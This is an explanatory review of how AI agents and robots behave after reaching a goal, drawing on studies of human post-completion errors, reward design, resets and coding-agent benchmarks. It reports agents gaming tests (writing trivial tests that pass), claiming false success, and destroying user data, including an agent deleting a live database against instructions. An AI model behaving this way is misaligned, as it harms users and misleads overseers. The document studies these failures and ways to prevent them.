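*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) gives another reason continuing can be worthwhile. Some models discard a correct answer while exploring alternatives and later return to it, and an answer reached twice in this way is much more likely to be right. In other cases, the model only repeatedly validates an already correct answer, which resembles the over-verification in CaPtain.

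The link between longer answers and lower accuracy is weaker evidence that extra reasoning does harm. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as answers got longer, across 960 answers by a small model, Nemotron-4B, to 30 AIME problems. Harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so this pattern could appear even if the extra reasoning helped. Among answers of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection, but this is also a correlation.

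In all these studies, the model itself decided when to stop. Researchers can also force a model to continue. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model called s1, by blocking its attempt to finish and adding the word "Wait". Continuing can repair wrong answers and overturn right ones, and a change in overall accuracy combines both effects. Suppose a model has 60 of 100 questions right when it tries to stop. If continuing repairs 10 wrong answers and overturns 4 right ones, its score rises to 66. To find out what happens after success, researchers have to separately track the 60 questions the model had right when it first tried to stop.

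The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes discard a correct answer they have been given and go back to working on the problem.

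## Clean-up steps that come after the main goal

An agent that keeps running after its work is done may add things nobody needs. An agent can also reach its main goal and stop while a required step remains. Psychologists call this a post-completion error when people do it, such as by leaving the original in the photocopier or walking away from a vending machine without their change.

Li, Blandford and colleagues (2005) point out in *Post-completion errors in problem solving* that a final "clean up" step is usually there because of the device or procedure and adds nothing to what the person wanted.

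### People who forget the last step

Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair published the best-known experiments in 1997. Their participants played a computer game in which they destroyed enemy ships with a weapon called the Phaser. They had to switch on a component called the Tracker to fire the Phaser, then switch it off after the enemy ship was destroyed. Leaving the Tracker on counted as a post-completion error.

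Some participants also had to remember letters while they played, which took up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Byrne and Bovair had measured each participant's working-memory capacity. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that high-capacity participants without the letter task left the Tracker on about 15% of the time, and low-capacity participants with it about 75% of the time. These two groups differed in both capacity and load, so the letter task alone doesn't explain the 60-point gap. Error rates did not differ significantly between the two groups in between, high-capacity participants with the letter task and low-capacity participants without it.

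Byrne and Bovair proposed that people have to hold the last step in working memory as a subgoal. If their memory is already full when they achieve the main goal, that subgoal is the one they are likely to forget.

A later theory adds that each step in a familiar procedure reminds people of the next. If so, people should forget the last step most often when they are interrupted just before it, because the interruption breaks the link to the previous step. The 2008 study tested this with 35 students and a simulated doughnut machine. The procedure had 20 steps, and the last was to clean the machine before turning to another computer for the next order. In some rounds, the screen switched to 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. Participants forgot to clean the machine significantly more often when the arithmetic came just before that step than when it came anywhere else. Some errors at other steps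 also became more common straight after an interruption.

The participants in these experiments knew what they were supposed to do. In the 2005 study, they solved six river-crossing puzzles in their heads, three of which ended with sending the empty boat (or its equivalent) back across. After a practice puzzle, all 36 participants in the analysis identified this step as part of the solution, and 33 rated it very important. They still left it out in 44 of 96 attempts.

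### Cues, reprimands and cash machines

Reminders work best just before the step they refer to. In a later version of the Phaser game, flashing arrows that appeared just before participants had to turn off the Tracker eliminated the error, whereas a static indicator shown earlier had no reliable effect. A static cue did seem to help in the river-crossing puzzles. Participants who typed their moves forgot the boat 59% of the time, compared with 32% for those who picked moves from a menu that listed the boat. However, the difference was significant in only one of the three puzzles when each was analyzed separately.

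Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which reprimanding people did not significantly reduce the error. Byrne and a colleague also tried praise, criticism and retraining on the Phaser game, but none worked better than practice alone. The error disappeared only when they redesigned the game so that players had to switch off the Tracker before completing the task.

Lockton, Harrison and Stanton (2010) explain in *The Design with Intent Method* that older cash machines paid out the money before returning the card, so customers who had what they came for left the card behind. Most machines now hold back the money until the customer takes the card. In a test of the two designs, nobody lost a card with the newer one, and withdrawals were at least 22% more time-efficient. However, customers who wanted a second transaction had to insert the card and enter the PIN again. Machines can largely avoid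 this by asking about further transactions earlier.

In *Justifying Usability Design Rules Based on a Formal Cognitive Model*, Curzon and Blandford (2005) built a logical model of a user from a few principles of how people act, such as that a person may take any action that seems plausible at that moment. They proved that if a machine follows a well-known design rule against post-completion errors, a user who behaves according to the model can't make the error for the reason the model describes. The proof doesn't cover people who forget for some other reason.

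### What carries over to a trained agent

The structure of the task carries over most directly from human errors to robots. One account attributes the photocopier error, in which people leave the original behind, to a false completion signal, because the copies come out while the original is still under the lid. A robot that is rewarded when a bowl reaches the table gets a similar signal if it has left the drawer open.

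People and robots can skip a clean-up step for different reasons. Someone who leaves the original in a photocopier knew to take it and will probably remember next time. A robot whose training episodes always ended when the bowl reached the table may leave the drawer open every time, because it never learned to close it.

The cash-machine remedy, which removes the need to remember the bank card, should work on both. Suppose the robot gets its reward for the bowl only if the drawer is already shut. It then has no chance of reward until it closes the drawer, so closing it earns credit like any other necessary step, even if the episode ends as soon as the reward arrives.

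The comparison with human working memory fits these agents less closely. A language model's instructions normally stay in its context word for word, whereas a human intention can fade. But a model can fail to act on text that is still there, and some programs shorten or summarise old text when the context grows too long. A robot policy that receives only the current camera image holds no intention that it could forget. Its only cue to close a drawer may be an image of the drawer open, so it gets no cue when the drawer is behind the camera.

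Of the human results, those on reprimands apply least to agents. A penalty during training changes the network that chooses the agent's actions, so the finding that reprimands don't help people is weak evidence about whether a penalty would help an agent.

### Duties that coding agents leave unfulfilled

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct data on language-model agents. It defines an obligation as a safety-critical action that an agent was required to take but didn't. An agent that legitimately uses a secret key and then leaves it in a file has done nothing forbidden, but it has an unfulfilled obligation.

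They first looked at SusVibes, a benchmark of programming tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. A language model read each insecure run and labelled the cause. The percentages below cover only runs in which the code worked:

| Share of working runs in which the agent | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| failed the security tests | 80.8% | 75.8% |
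| left an obligation unfulfilled | 56.9% | 45.6% |
| did something forbidden | 30.0% | 33.5% |

The last two rows add up to more than the first because some runs had both problems.

The 56.9% figure includes missed obligations that weren't clean-up steps, so it isn't the rate at which agents forget to clean up. In one of these runs, the agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It stopped when the tests passed, but the server still accepted old sessions that should have expired. The missing check was part of building the feature properly, not a clean-up step. Feng and colleagues don't report separately how many obligations were clean-up steps.

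Feng and colleagues' benchmark, ObligationBench, gives a rough idea of which kinds of obligations agents leave unfulfilled. It contains 120 runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations, and 120 runs with none. Of the 339, 93 involve data exposure, which includes sensitive data left behind, and 53 involve accounts, permissions or sessions that stay usable for longer or more widely than they should. Clean-up steps are probably most common in these two groups, which make up 43% of the total, but the first also includes poor access controls, and the other groups may contain some clean-up too. The researchers selected the 240 runs from 5,684, most of which involved nothing relevant to safety, so the even split doesn't show how often agents fail.

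The benchmark tests whether a second model, reading the record of a finished run, can list the obligations the agent still had. Among existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of obligations, 48.97%. No existing model produced a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had obligations.

Older obligations were harder to find. On average, five models found 42.82% of obligations when the earliest was at most four actions from the end of the run, and 25.48% when it was more than sixteen actions away. The share also fell from 58.33% for runs with one obligation to 23.56% for runs with five. This looks a little like the effect of a full working memory, but these models were reading someone else's record, not carrying out a task themselves. Longer runs may also have contained subtler obligations.

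### A reminder when the agent tries to stop

Feng and colleagues also tested reminders, the equivalent of the flashing arrows. They gave an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B 186 tasks from SusVibes and varied what happened the first time it tried to end each run. In one condition, they let it stop. In another, they asked it to recheck for security problems in general. In the other conditions, a second model read the run and sent the agent a list of specific obligations, and the agent could continue working. One of these models was ObligationGuard, a small model they had trained on 40,000 synthetic examples.

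| What the agent received | Code worked | Code worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| A general reminder | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| A list from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| A list from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

The general reminder raised the number of secure solutions only from 12 to 15, while a list from ObligationGuard raised it to 28. The agent could therefore do much of the missing work once it was told what was missing. This is consistent with the human studies, in which an effective cue had to relate to the particular step and come just before it.

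Continuing after the first attempt to stop also did some damage. With ObligationGuard's lists, 16 of the 39 working but insecure solutions became secure, but 3 of the 39 stopped working, and 1 of the 12 solutions that were already secure became insecure. Repairs easily outnumbered losses here, where few solutions were secure at first, but as with extra passes over a finished port, the balance would be worse in a project that was already mostly secure.

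False alarms add to this risk. In ObligationBench runs where nothing was left to do, ObligationGuard still listed an obligation in about 11% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in about 21%.

### Remembering to do something later

A post-completion step is one case of what psychologists call prospective memory, remembering to do something when the right time or event arrives. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test this in language-model agents. The agent goes through a simulated week and must keep up an ongoing activity while deciding whether any deferred task is due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes 80 decision steps, with some tasks tied to a time and others to an event.

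The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 65.1%. F1 combines the share of due tasks that an agent carries out with the share of its actions that were due, so both forgetting and acting too early lower the score. Liu and Gabriel tried eight configurations for each model, and no single strategy was best for every model.

PM-Bench doesn't measure post-completion errors, though. Its deferred tasks come due during an activity that continues, whereas a post-completion step comes due because the main goal has been reached. An agent could be good at noticing that it is three o'clock and still skip the clean-up once its code works, or it could miss the time but remember to clean up.

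The second experiment in the telecoms support study by Wang and colleagues does compare the end of a task with the middle. The agents had to report throughout the task which stage the work had reached. The researchers wrote 12 short scenarios, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, and asked each model to continue from fixed points in them. If models behaved like people who leave the original in a photocopier after getting their copies, they would neglect the reporting most once the task was done.

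Six of the seven models in the main comparison instead reported correctly more often at completion than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Most models sent another report after the final one in 90–100% of cases, even though they were supposed to send no more.

This result is evidence against the idea that reaching the goal generally makes a language model drop its remaining duties, but it doesn't show that models are good at clean-up. Many of the failures in the middle came from models calling the next tool instead of writing a report, and at the end there was no next tool to call. People also routinely expect a final report from an assistant, whereas they don't routinely expect it to delete a temporary file.

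GPT-6 Astra's false claims of success with the dishwasher door still open look more like the human error of forgetting a clean-up step. But the agent might have misjudged whether the door was open, or never planned to close it, and the score is the same in all three cases.

### Work that passes its tests

Leftovers in code are easy to miss because they rarely break anything. If an agent writes a script to reproduce a bug, fixes the bug and leaves the script in the project folder, every test still passes. The tests also pass if the agent leaves in a line that prints debugging information or doesn't update the manual to match how the program now works.

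In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects and compared test results with human review. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix even each solution that passed, because of problems such as too few new tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

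These results come from a small sample and a model that is now well out of date. They also mix several kinds of unfinished work. Formatting the code is a fair example of a final clean-up step, but writing tests for a new feature is part of the main job in most projects. A better way to measure leftovers would be to list every file the agent created or changed and have a reviewer identify which ones the finished project needs.

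*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes what Fu saw while training and evaluating coding agents. Some agents guessed which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones themselves and ended the run as soon as those passed. Fu also cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to write both the tests and the code. It learned to write a test that covered only an empty list and a function that always returned an empty list.

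In these cases the agent stops at a goal it has set too low. This differs from a person who reaches the real goal but forgets the steps that follow, for whom a reminder at the right moment is usually enough. The agent may still have most of the work to do. Fu reports that a crude loop that forces the agent to continue helps a lot, but gives no measurements of the improvement or of how often agents leave scripts and debugging code behind.

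### Clean-up that destroys something

An agent can also clean up too much. In one of the synthetic examples that Feng and colleagues used to train ObligationGuard, an agent has to restore a customer's missing invoices from an encrypted backup, which it decrypts into a temporary file. Afterwards it must delete the temporary file, because an attacker could read it, but keep the encrypted backup and the restored invoices, because deleting those too would lose the data.

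Returning the card early works for a cash machine because the machine no longer needs it, but the agent needs the decrypted file until it has restored the last invoice. Clean-up therefore has to come last, and the success condition would have to include it, along with a check that the backup and the invoices are still there.

Several users have reported agents that destroyed files or data. In three widely reported cases from 2025, the damage came at different points in the work:

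- Clean-up was the task. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows then gave each file the name of the missing folder, so each one overwrote the last.
- Clean-up was a step along the way. A user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, was trying to fix an app and needed to clear its cache, a store of temporary files. The agent ran the delete command on the whole drive instead of the project's folder.
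- Nobody had asked for clean-up. An agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, while it was under instructions to change nothing. Lemkin was later able to recover the data.

These cases show that agents can delete the wrong thing, which is a reason to be careful about asking for more clean-up. They aren't evidence about what agents do after success, because none of these agents finished its main task and then destroyed the result while tidying up. They are also individual reports, with no count of how often agents deleted files without trouble.

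Whether an agent should delete a file depends on how sure it is that nobody needs it. Suppose leaving a useless file behind costs 1 and deleting a needed one costs 100. If u is the chance that somebody needs the file, deleting it is the better choice when

(1 − u) × 1 > u × 100

that is, when u is below about 1%. An agent can often be that sure about a file it created itself ten minutes earlier, provided it kept a record of doing so. It can seldom be that sure about a file it found in the folder with "temp" in its name.

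It is easy to get this balance wrong in a training score. If the score subtracts points for leftover files but doesn't check for wrongly deleted ones, the loss of 100 from deleting a needed file counts as 0, and the agent scores best by deleting any file that has the slightest chance of being useless. The same happens if every training run ends before anyone tries to open the missing file.

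## Training agents to take care after success

When the reward doesn't measure part of the result, an agent has no reason to protect that part. Developers can change what the reward measures, let training episodes continue past the first success, or add examples of agents finishing carefully. They can also restrict what the agent can do, which limits the damage but doesn't change what the agent has learned.

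### Holding the result for a set time

The smallest change is to require the success condition to hold for several steps in a row. *Vegetable Peeling* (2024) did this for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation and then has to grip it firmly. For eight consecutive steps, the object had to be within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of the target and every fingertip had to touch it. A hand can pass a single-step test while the object is still turning, and delays and noise can then make the object swing back and forth around the target.

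The longer test creates a problem for the value estimate. A good grip is worth more after seven good steps than after one, but the hand's observations could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the researchers added a progress counter to the observations:

I = (consecutive good steps so far) / 8

With this rule, losing the grip during the eight steps delays or forfeits the reward. The incentive to keep hold ends once the count reaches eight. The creeping cup in the first example would have passed an eight-step test, because it didn't tip over until 60 steps after the robot placed it.

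A longer hold also makes the reward rarer. Suppose noise pushes the object out of tolerance on 5% of steps, independently. A given eight-step stretch then passes 66% of the time, and a given 25-step stretch passes 28%. An untrained policy that meets the condition on 30% of steps would pass a given eight-step stretch about once in 15,000 tries, so it might never receive the reward.

A strict time window can also reject good results. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) tested a two-armed robot that passes a cube from one gripper to the other. The strict test normally required the receiving gripper to hold the cube alone for half a second, within two seconds of the first success. One version of the robot's policy had 183 successes that failed this test. When the policy kept running, the robot still held the cube ten seconds later in 120 of those cases, so most of the rejected handovers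 were secure but slow.

### Rewarding every step, or every change

Designers can instead reward the agent for every step on which the success condition holds. The spacecraft described earlier docked after training with this kind of reward, while a policy trained without it never completed the task.

But this reward can make an agent hold on to its result. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to catch a ball in a cup without ever resetting the simulation. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent got the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch and failed when a test started with the ball below the cup.

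Clinging can also stop a robot from moving on. Suppose a robot has placed a cup but still has its gripper around the handle, with 60 steps left. It gets 1 point per step while the cup is upright, and backing away has a 2% chance of knocking the cup over. Backing away therefore loses about 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points on average. If the next job is worth only 1 point, the robot scores higher on average by staying where it is.

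An alternative is to pay for changes in the result. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, use this rule in a grid world where an agent builds and removes patterns. If V(s) is the number of points that a state of the board is worth, the reward for a step is

R = V(s′) − V(s)

The agent gains points when it completes part of a goal pattern and loses them if the pattern later breaks. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole run add up to V(final state) − V(first state), where V is the number of points a state is worth. The total therefore depends only on where the run ends, as with success at end, but the agent receives the loss at the step where the pattern breaks. The robot that places a cup at step 40 and knocks it over at step 60 gets +1 at step 40 and −1 at step 60, while a final-state score gives it one 0 for the whole run.

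Under this rule, the robot with its gripper around the handle risks only 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 points by backing away, so it moves on to the next job. The benefit depends on the learning algorithm using the individual rewards, which outcome credit does not do because it adds them up and spreads the total over every action.

Discounting weakens the rule slightly, because a temporary success still earns some reward, though less than a lasting one. With γ = 0.99, if the robot places a cup and knocks it over 25 steps later, the discounted return at the time of placement is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 0.22.

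All these rules need episodes that continue after success, which takes more simulation time. A robot that solves its task at step 30 of an 80-step episode spends the other 50 steps in a solved scene. Zang and colleagues saved this time by resetting each environment as soon as the task was done. A designer could continue only one successful run in five, which would cut the average length to 40 steps and still produce some data on what follows success. The other four runs should end as truncations, or the agent would learn that a solved scene usually brings no further reward.

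### Starting the next goal from the last result

An agent wastes less time after success if it has something else to do. When a robot reaches its goal, the training program can set a new goal without resetting the world, so the final state of one task becomes the starting state of the next.

In *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), a robot hand turns a cube to a target orientation and must hold it there for 0.4 seconds. The program then picks a new target, with the cube still in the hand. It resets the simulation only after 120 seconds, or earlier if the hand loses the cube or fails to reach a target within 10 seconds. The researchers expected this to prevent short-sighted behaviour and make the hand less sensitive to how it starts.

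Giving the hand a new goal after each success can teach it to take care in two ways. It practises starting from whatever grip it ended up with, and it can get credit for ending with a good grip, which makes the next goal easier. The second effect works only if the learning algorithm counts the value of the next goal when it evaluates how the hand reached the last one. In this set-up, reaching a goal sends the algorithm a termination signal, which cuts off that value. The hand therefore learns to recover from awkward grips but gets no direct training signal from the next goal to avoid them.

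*Learning Time-Optimal and Speed-Adjustable Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* (2024) uses a stricter version. The program checks the object's orientation at the end of a set period, five seconds in the simplest case, and continues the episode with a new goal if the object is in place. A hand that reaches the goal after two seconds has to keep the object there for the other three. The researchers report that this leads to well-controlled grasps at the end of each turn. In their tests, however, they recorded when the object first came close enough to the target, which doesn't measure how well the hand held it afterwards.

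Long sequences of goals are also a demanding test. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), each trial continued until the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one goal, or completed 50 goals. A full solution took 43 successive flips and face turns. The best policy completed 26.8 goals on average and reached 43 in two of ten trials. If every goal were equally likely to succeed, a policy with a success rate of about 96% per goal would reach 43 that often, so a policy that looks reliable on single goals can still fail most long sequences.

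A single snapshot may not show whether a result is ready for the next task. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023) trained a chain of robot-hand skills and a model that estimates whether one skill can follow another. In a block-building task, success rose as the model's input covered a longer history of states, and levelled off at about ten steps. This may be because a block at rest and a block about to slip can look the same at a single moment.

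Giving an agent a new goal after each success gives it a reason to protect only what it will need again. A robot hand that keeps turning the same cube needs to hold on to it for the next turn. But if a robot puts a cup on a saucer and then has to move a bowl, it has no reason to avoid knocking over the cup unless the reward for moving the bowl also requires the cup to be upright.

### Training with resets at a price

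New goals are one way to create a continuing task, in which the agent's experience isn't divided into episodes and reward after a reset still counts. If something goes wrong, the program can reset the world and give the agent a penalty c.

In a continuing task, an agent that has finished one job and left the scene tidy expects further reward V from the next. If it makes a mess that needs a reset, the expected reward falls to about V − c, where c is the penalty for the reset. An action with probability p of causing a mess therefore lowers the expected reward by about pc. With a penalty of 10 points and a 10% chance of knocking over a cup, the expected loss is 1 point. The incentive to take care comes entirely from the penalty, and it works only if a fallen cup triggers a reset.

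Wan and colleagues also compared learning algorithms on 21 continuing tasks. Fifteen were simulated robot tasks, of which five had no resets, five reset automatically, and five let the agent choose when to reset. The other six were Atari games. They tested DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on the robot tasks, and DQN, SAC and PPO on the games.

For the tasks without resets, they also measured how much a few random resets would help. They tried resetting once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps on average and kept the best result. The percentages are changes in how far the final policy's reward exceeded that of a random policy:

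| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | +370% | +465% | +1,384% | +9% |
| Humanoid standing up | +35% | +47% | +201% | +13% |
| Ant that can right itself | +37% | +46% | +150% | +34% |
| Reaching a target | not meaningful | +0.6% | +5.5% | +2.5% |
| Pushing an object | +2.0% | −1.2% | −0.4% | +0.4% |

The last two tasks are the closest to practical robot work. In the reaching task, the target moved every 50 steps and the arm stayed where it was, so each attempt began where the last one ended. TD3 and SAC learned decent policies in most runs, while DDPG collapsed in half of its runs after doing well, and most of PPO's policies didn't reach the targets. The pushing task is a weaker test of whether a robot looks after its results, because the program moved the object every 100 steps and so undid what the robot had finished.

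Wan and colleagues found two reasons for the large gaps in the other tasks. The humanoid trained with DDPG got stuck in a low position, which a random reset would have ended. The swimmer's body angle drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns. A full turn leaves the body in the same position, but the network received a number it had never received before. When they kept the angles within a single turn, the results for DDPG, TD3 and SAC improved by 1,608%, 347% and 1,027%. Some of the difficulty of training without resets therefore came from how the agent's observations were encoded.

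The humanoid described earlier needed far fewer resets when the penalty for each reset was higher, and this was the usual pattern. In the tasks with automatic resets, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the number of resets in 15 of 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, usually with little change in reward. The four-legged ant was an exception with two algorithms. With one of them, DDPG, its reward per step fell from 7.13 to 4.60, and it needed more resets.

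When the agent controlled resets, it used an extra action to set the probability of a reset. In many cases the agent did about as well as with automatic resets, and PPO did better with two of the robots. For the humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse, and DDPG's final policy did worse than random actions with automatic resets. An agent that decides when to ask for a reset first has to recognise that it can't recover by itself, which is hard to learn for a robot with so many possible positions.

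An agent trained this way may also need to look far ahead. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, and with γ = 0.999 it counts for about 61%. But on the humanoid with automatic resets, raising γ to 0.999 reduced every algorithm's results by 42% to 75%. The average reward adds a large constant to every state's value, and errors in estimating that constant can hide the smaller differences between good and bad actions.

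A method called reward centering removes much of the constant. It subtracts a running estimate R̄ of the average reward when it calculates the error in a value estimate:

error = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

Across the 15 robot tasks, this improved average reward by 9% with PPO, 22% with TD3, 51% with DDPG and 158% with SAC. Most of the SAC gain came from the swimmer task, and the average gain over the other 14 tasks was 7%. Centering reduced the harm from a high γ but didn't eliminate it.

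Training on continuing tasks is different from letting an agent keep learning after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning whenever they still receive feedback, and point out that resets are rarely available in real use. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Its developers update it from users' responses every one and a half to two hours, and one such model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. However, its training counts only the immediate reward for each suggestion. A suggestion that the programmer accepts and deletes an hour later earns the same reward as one that stays, so more learning doesn't train the system to take later results into account.

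### Learning to undo

On a real robot, someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to do this. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return the world to its starting state. Both learn from the same experience.

The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program looks up Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's expected reward after that action. If the reset policy gets 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that it can still undo what has happened. The program blocks the action and hands over control when

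Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

A person or the simulator resets the world only if the reset policy fails several times in a row. Estimates for unfamiliar states can be wrong, so the researchers trained several networks to make the same estimate. A cautious version of the method blocks an action if any network gives it a low value.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In another grid world, two goals gave the same reward, but one trapped the agent permanently. The check kept the agent out of the trap, which the reward alone gave it no reason to avoid. On a simulated pushing task, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. With a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training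 and earned substantially more reward.

The method also solved the ball-in-cup problem. The reset policy took the ball out after each catch, so the forward policy kept practising.

This remedy trains a reset policy to undo finished work, which is useful in training but a problem when the agent should protect its result, such as a table the robot has set for a guest. The check can also block tasks with irreversible results, such as gluing a handle onto a cup. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can reset from at least one state with the maximum reward.

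Later work showed that resets help agents learn. Wan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which several algorithms designed to learn with few resets performed significantly worse without any. Resets had kept the agents near the starting and goal states. Without them, an agent can spend much of its training in states that have little to do with the task.

### Scoring what happens after the agent leaves

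The methods so far let the agent keep acting. SafeLife instead measures what happens to the world after the agent has finished.

Its world is a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent gets points for building patterns in blue areas and removing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward, but it can easily damage them. A pattern may look almost intact when the agent leaves and fall apart 30 steps later.

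Wainwright and Eckersley measure such damage in four steps:

1. After the agent finishes at step t, they let the grid run for another 1,000 steps and record every state.
2. They start again from the same level without an agent, run it for t steps, and record the next 1,000 states.
3. For each location, they calculate how often a green cell was there in each recording.
4. They calculate the smallest total cost of turning one set of averages into the other, called the earth-mover distance.

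Moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5) units of damage, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Creating or destroying a cell counts as 1. A pattern that ends up slightly out of place therefore counts as much less damage than one that disappears.

Averaging over 1,000 states matters because some patterns keep changing. Two snapshots of an oscillating pattern could differ just because they were taken at different moments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the extra time also lets the world settle, since a small disturbance can grow long after the episode ends.

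The trained agents completed their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. A simple penalty for changing the environment produced safe behaviour only in limited situations.

It is difficult to choose what such a penalty should compare the agent's effects with. If it compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may gain by undoing its own useful work. A robot could place the cup, collect its reward and then put the cup back where it was. The penalty could instead compare each action with doing nothing for one step. But for a driver, doing nothing can mean taking both hands off the wheel. Wainwright and Eckersley use this example to show that the penalty can encourage inaction when safety requires the agent to act.

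In SafeLife too, an agent that lingers after success could cause damage even if it does nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that cells next to the agent can neither come to life nor die, so the agent can disturb a changing pattern just by standing beside it.

Wainwright and Eckersley intended the 1,000-step measure only for testing. If designers also trained agents on it, the agents might learn to protect green cells specifically rather than to avoid side effects in general. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning* keeps the training signal partly separate from the test measure. It trains a second agent on a side-effect signal available at each step, then reports the post-episode measure on levels the agents haven't seen.

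The same approach would detect a cup slowly sliding off its saucer after the robot has stopped, but it would detect the robot knocking the cup over while returning to rest only if the program let the robot finish that movement first.

### Teaching an agent when to switch to stopping

In imitation learning, designers can change the examples or how the network learns from them. GR00T's no-action training changed the examples, and it taught the robot to respond to empty instructions rather than to finished tasks.

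*Focused Blind Switching Manipulation Based on Constrained and Regional Touch States* (2025) deals more directly with finished tasks. A robot hand had to open a cap by touch, recognise that it was open, and stop. The researchers counted opening the cap and stopping as a complete success, and opening it without stopping as a partial success. Of the four versions of the network they compared, the one with both added constraints in its training loss and an attention mechanism (which helps a network weight the most relevant inputs) had the highest rates of complete and partial success. Versions without the constraints often kept turning after the cap was open.

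Here, whether the hand switched to stopping depended on how the network learned to represent touch. Adding more examples of a motionless hand might not help a network that can't distinguish a closed cap from an open one by touch. The researchers ran only two attempts for each combination of object and position, so small differences between versions mean little.

Rewarding language-model agents for calling finish can have a similar effect, but CaPtain went back to checking, which shows that training must also credit that reward to the decision to stop.

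### Training coding agents on the state of the workspace

Tests check only part of what a coding agent leaves behind. A reward can also depend on the final state of the project's files, including everything the agent changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes an early example. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex coding agent, to run tests until they passed and to write code close to what human reviewers prefer. If reviewers dislike leftover debugging lines, this kind of reward can penalize those lines even when every test passes.

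OpenAI later trained its agents to protect other people's work. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the agent was working. The agent was rewarded for not undoing those edits, whether or not any test covered them.

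OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for the next two coding models. Together with later system cards, they give these scores for avoiding destructive actions, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Score | What OpenAI reports about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | earlier model, for comparison |
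| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | trained with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | trained with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | same training, plus added prompting in the command-line tool |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | also trained to revert its own changes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | comparison model for GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | trained to avoid overwriting without extra cautious prompting |

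The scores rose, but it is unclear how much the training contributed, because each model also differed from the last in many other ways. The first model trained with a simulated user improved by only 0.05. The largest rise came when OpenAI also began prompting the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that earlier evaluations used such prompts, so part of GPT-5.6's lower score may come from removing them.

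An agent can also get a perfect avoidance score by changing nothing, so OpenAI reports a combined score for completing a difficult task correctly without overwriting anything the agent shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44, about half their scores for avoidance alone.

Cleaning up after a long run proved harder than leaving other people's edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training agents to reverse their own changes at the end of long runs while keeping a simulated user's work. The agent has to remember which changes were its own, since user and agent may have edited the same files. The results on difficult examples were:

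| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
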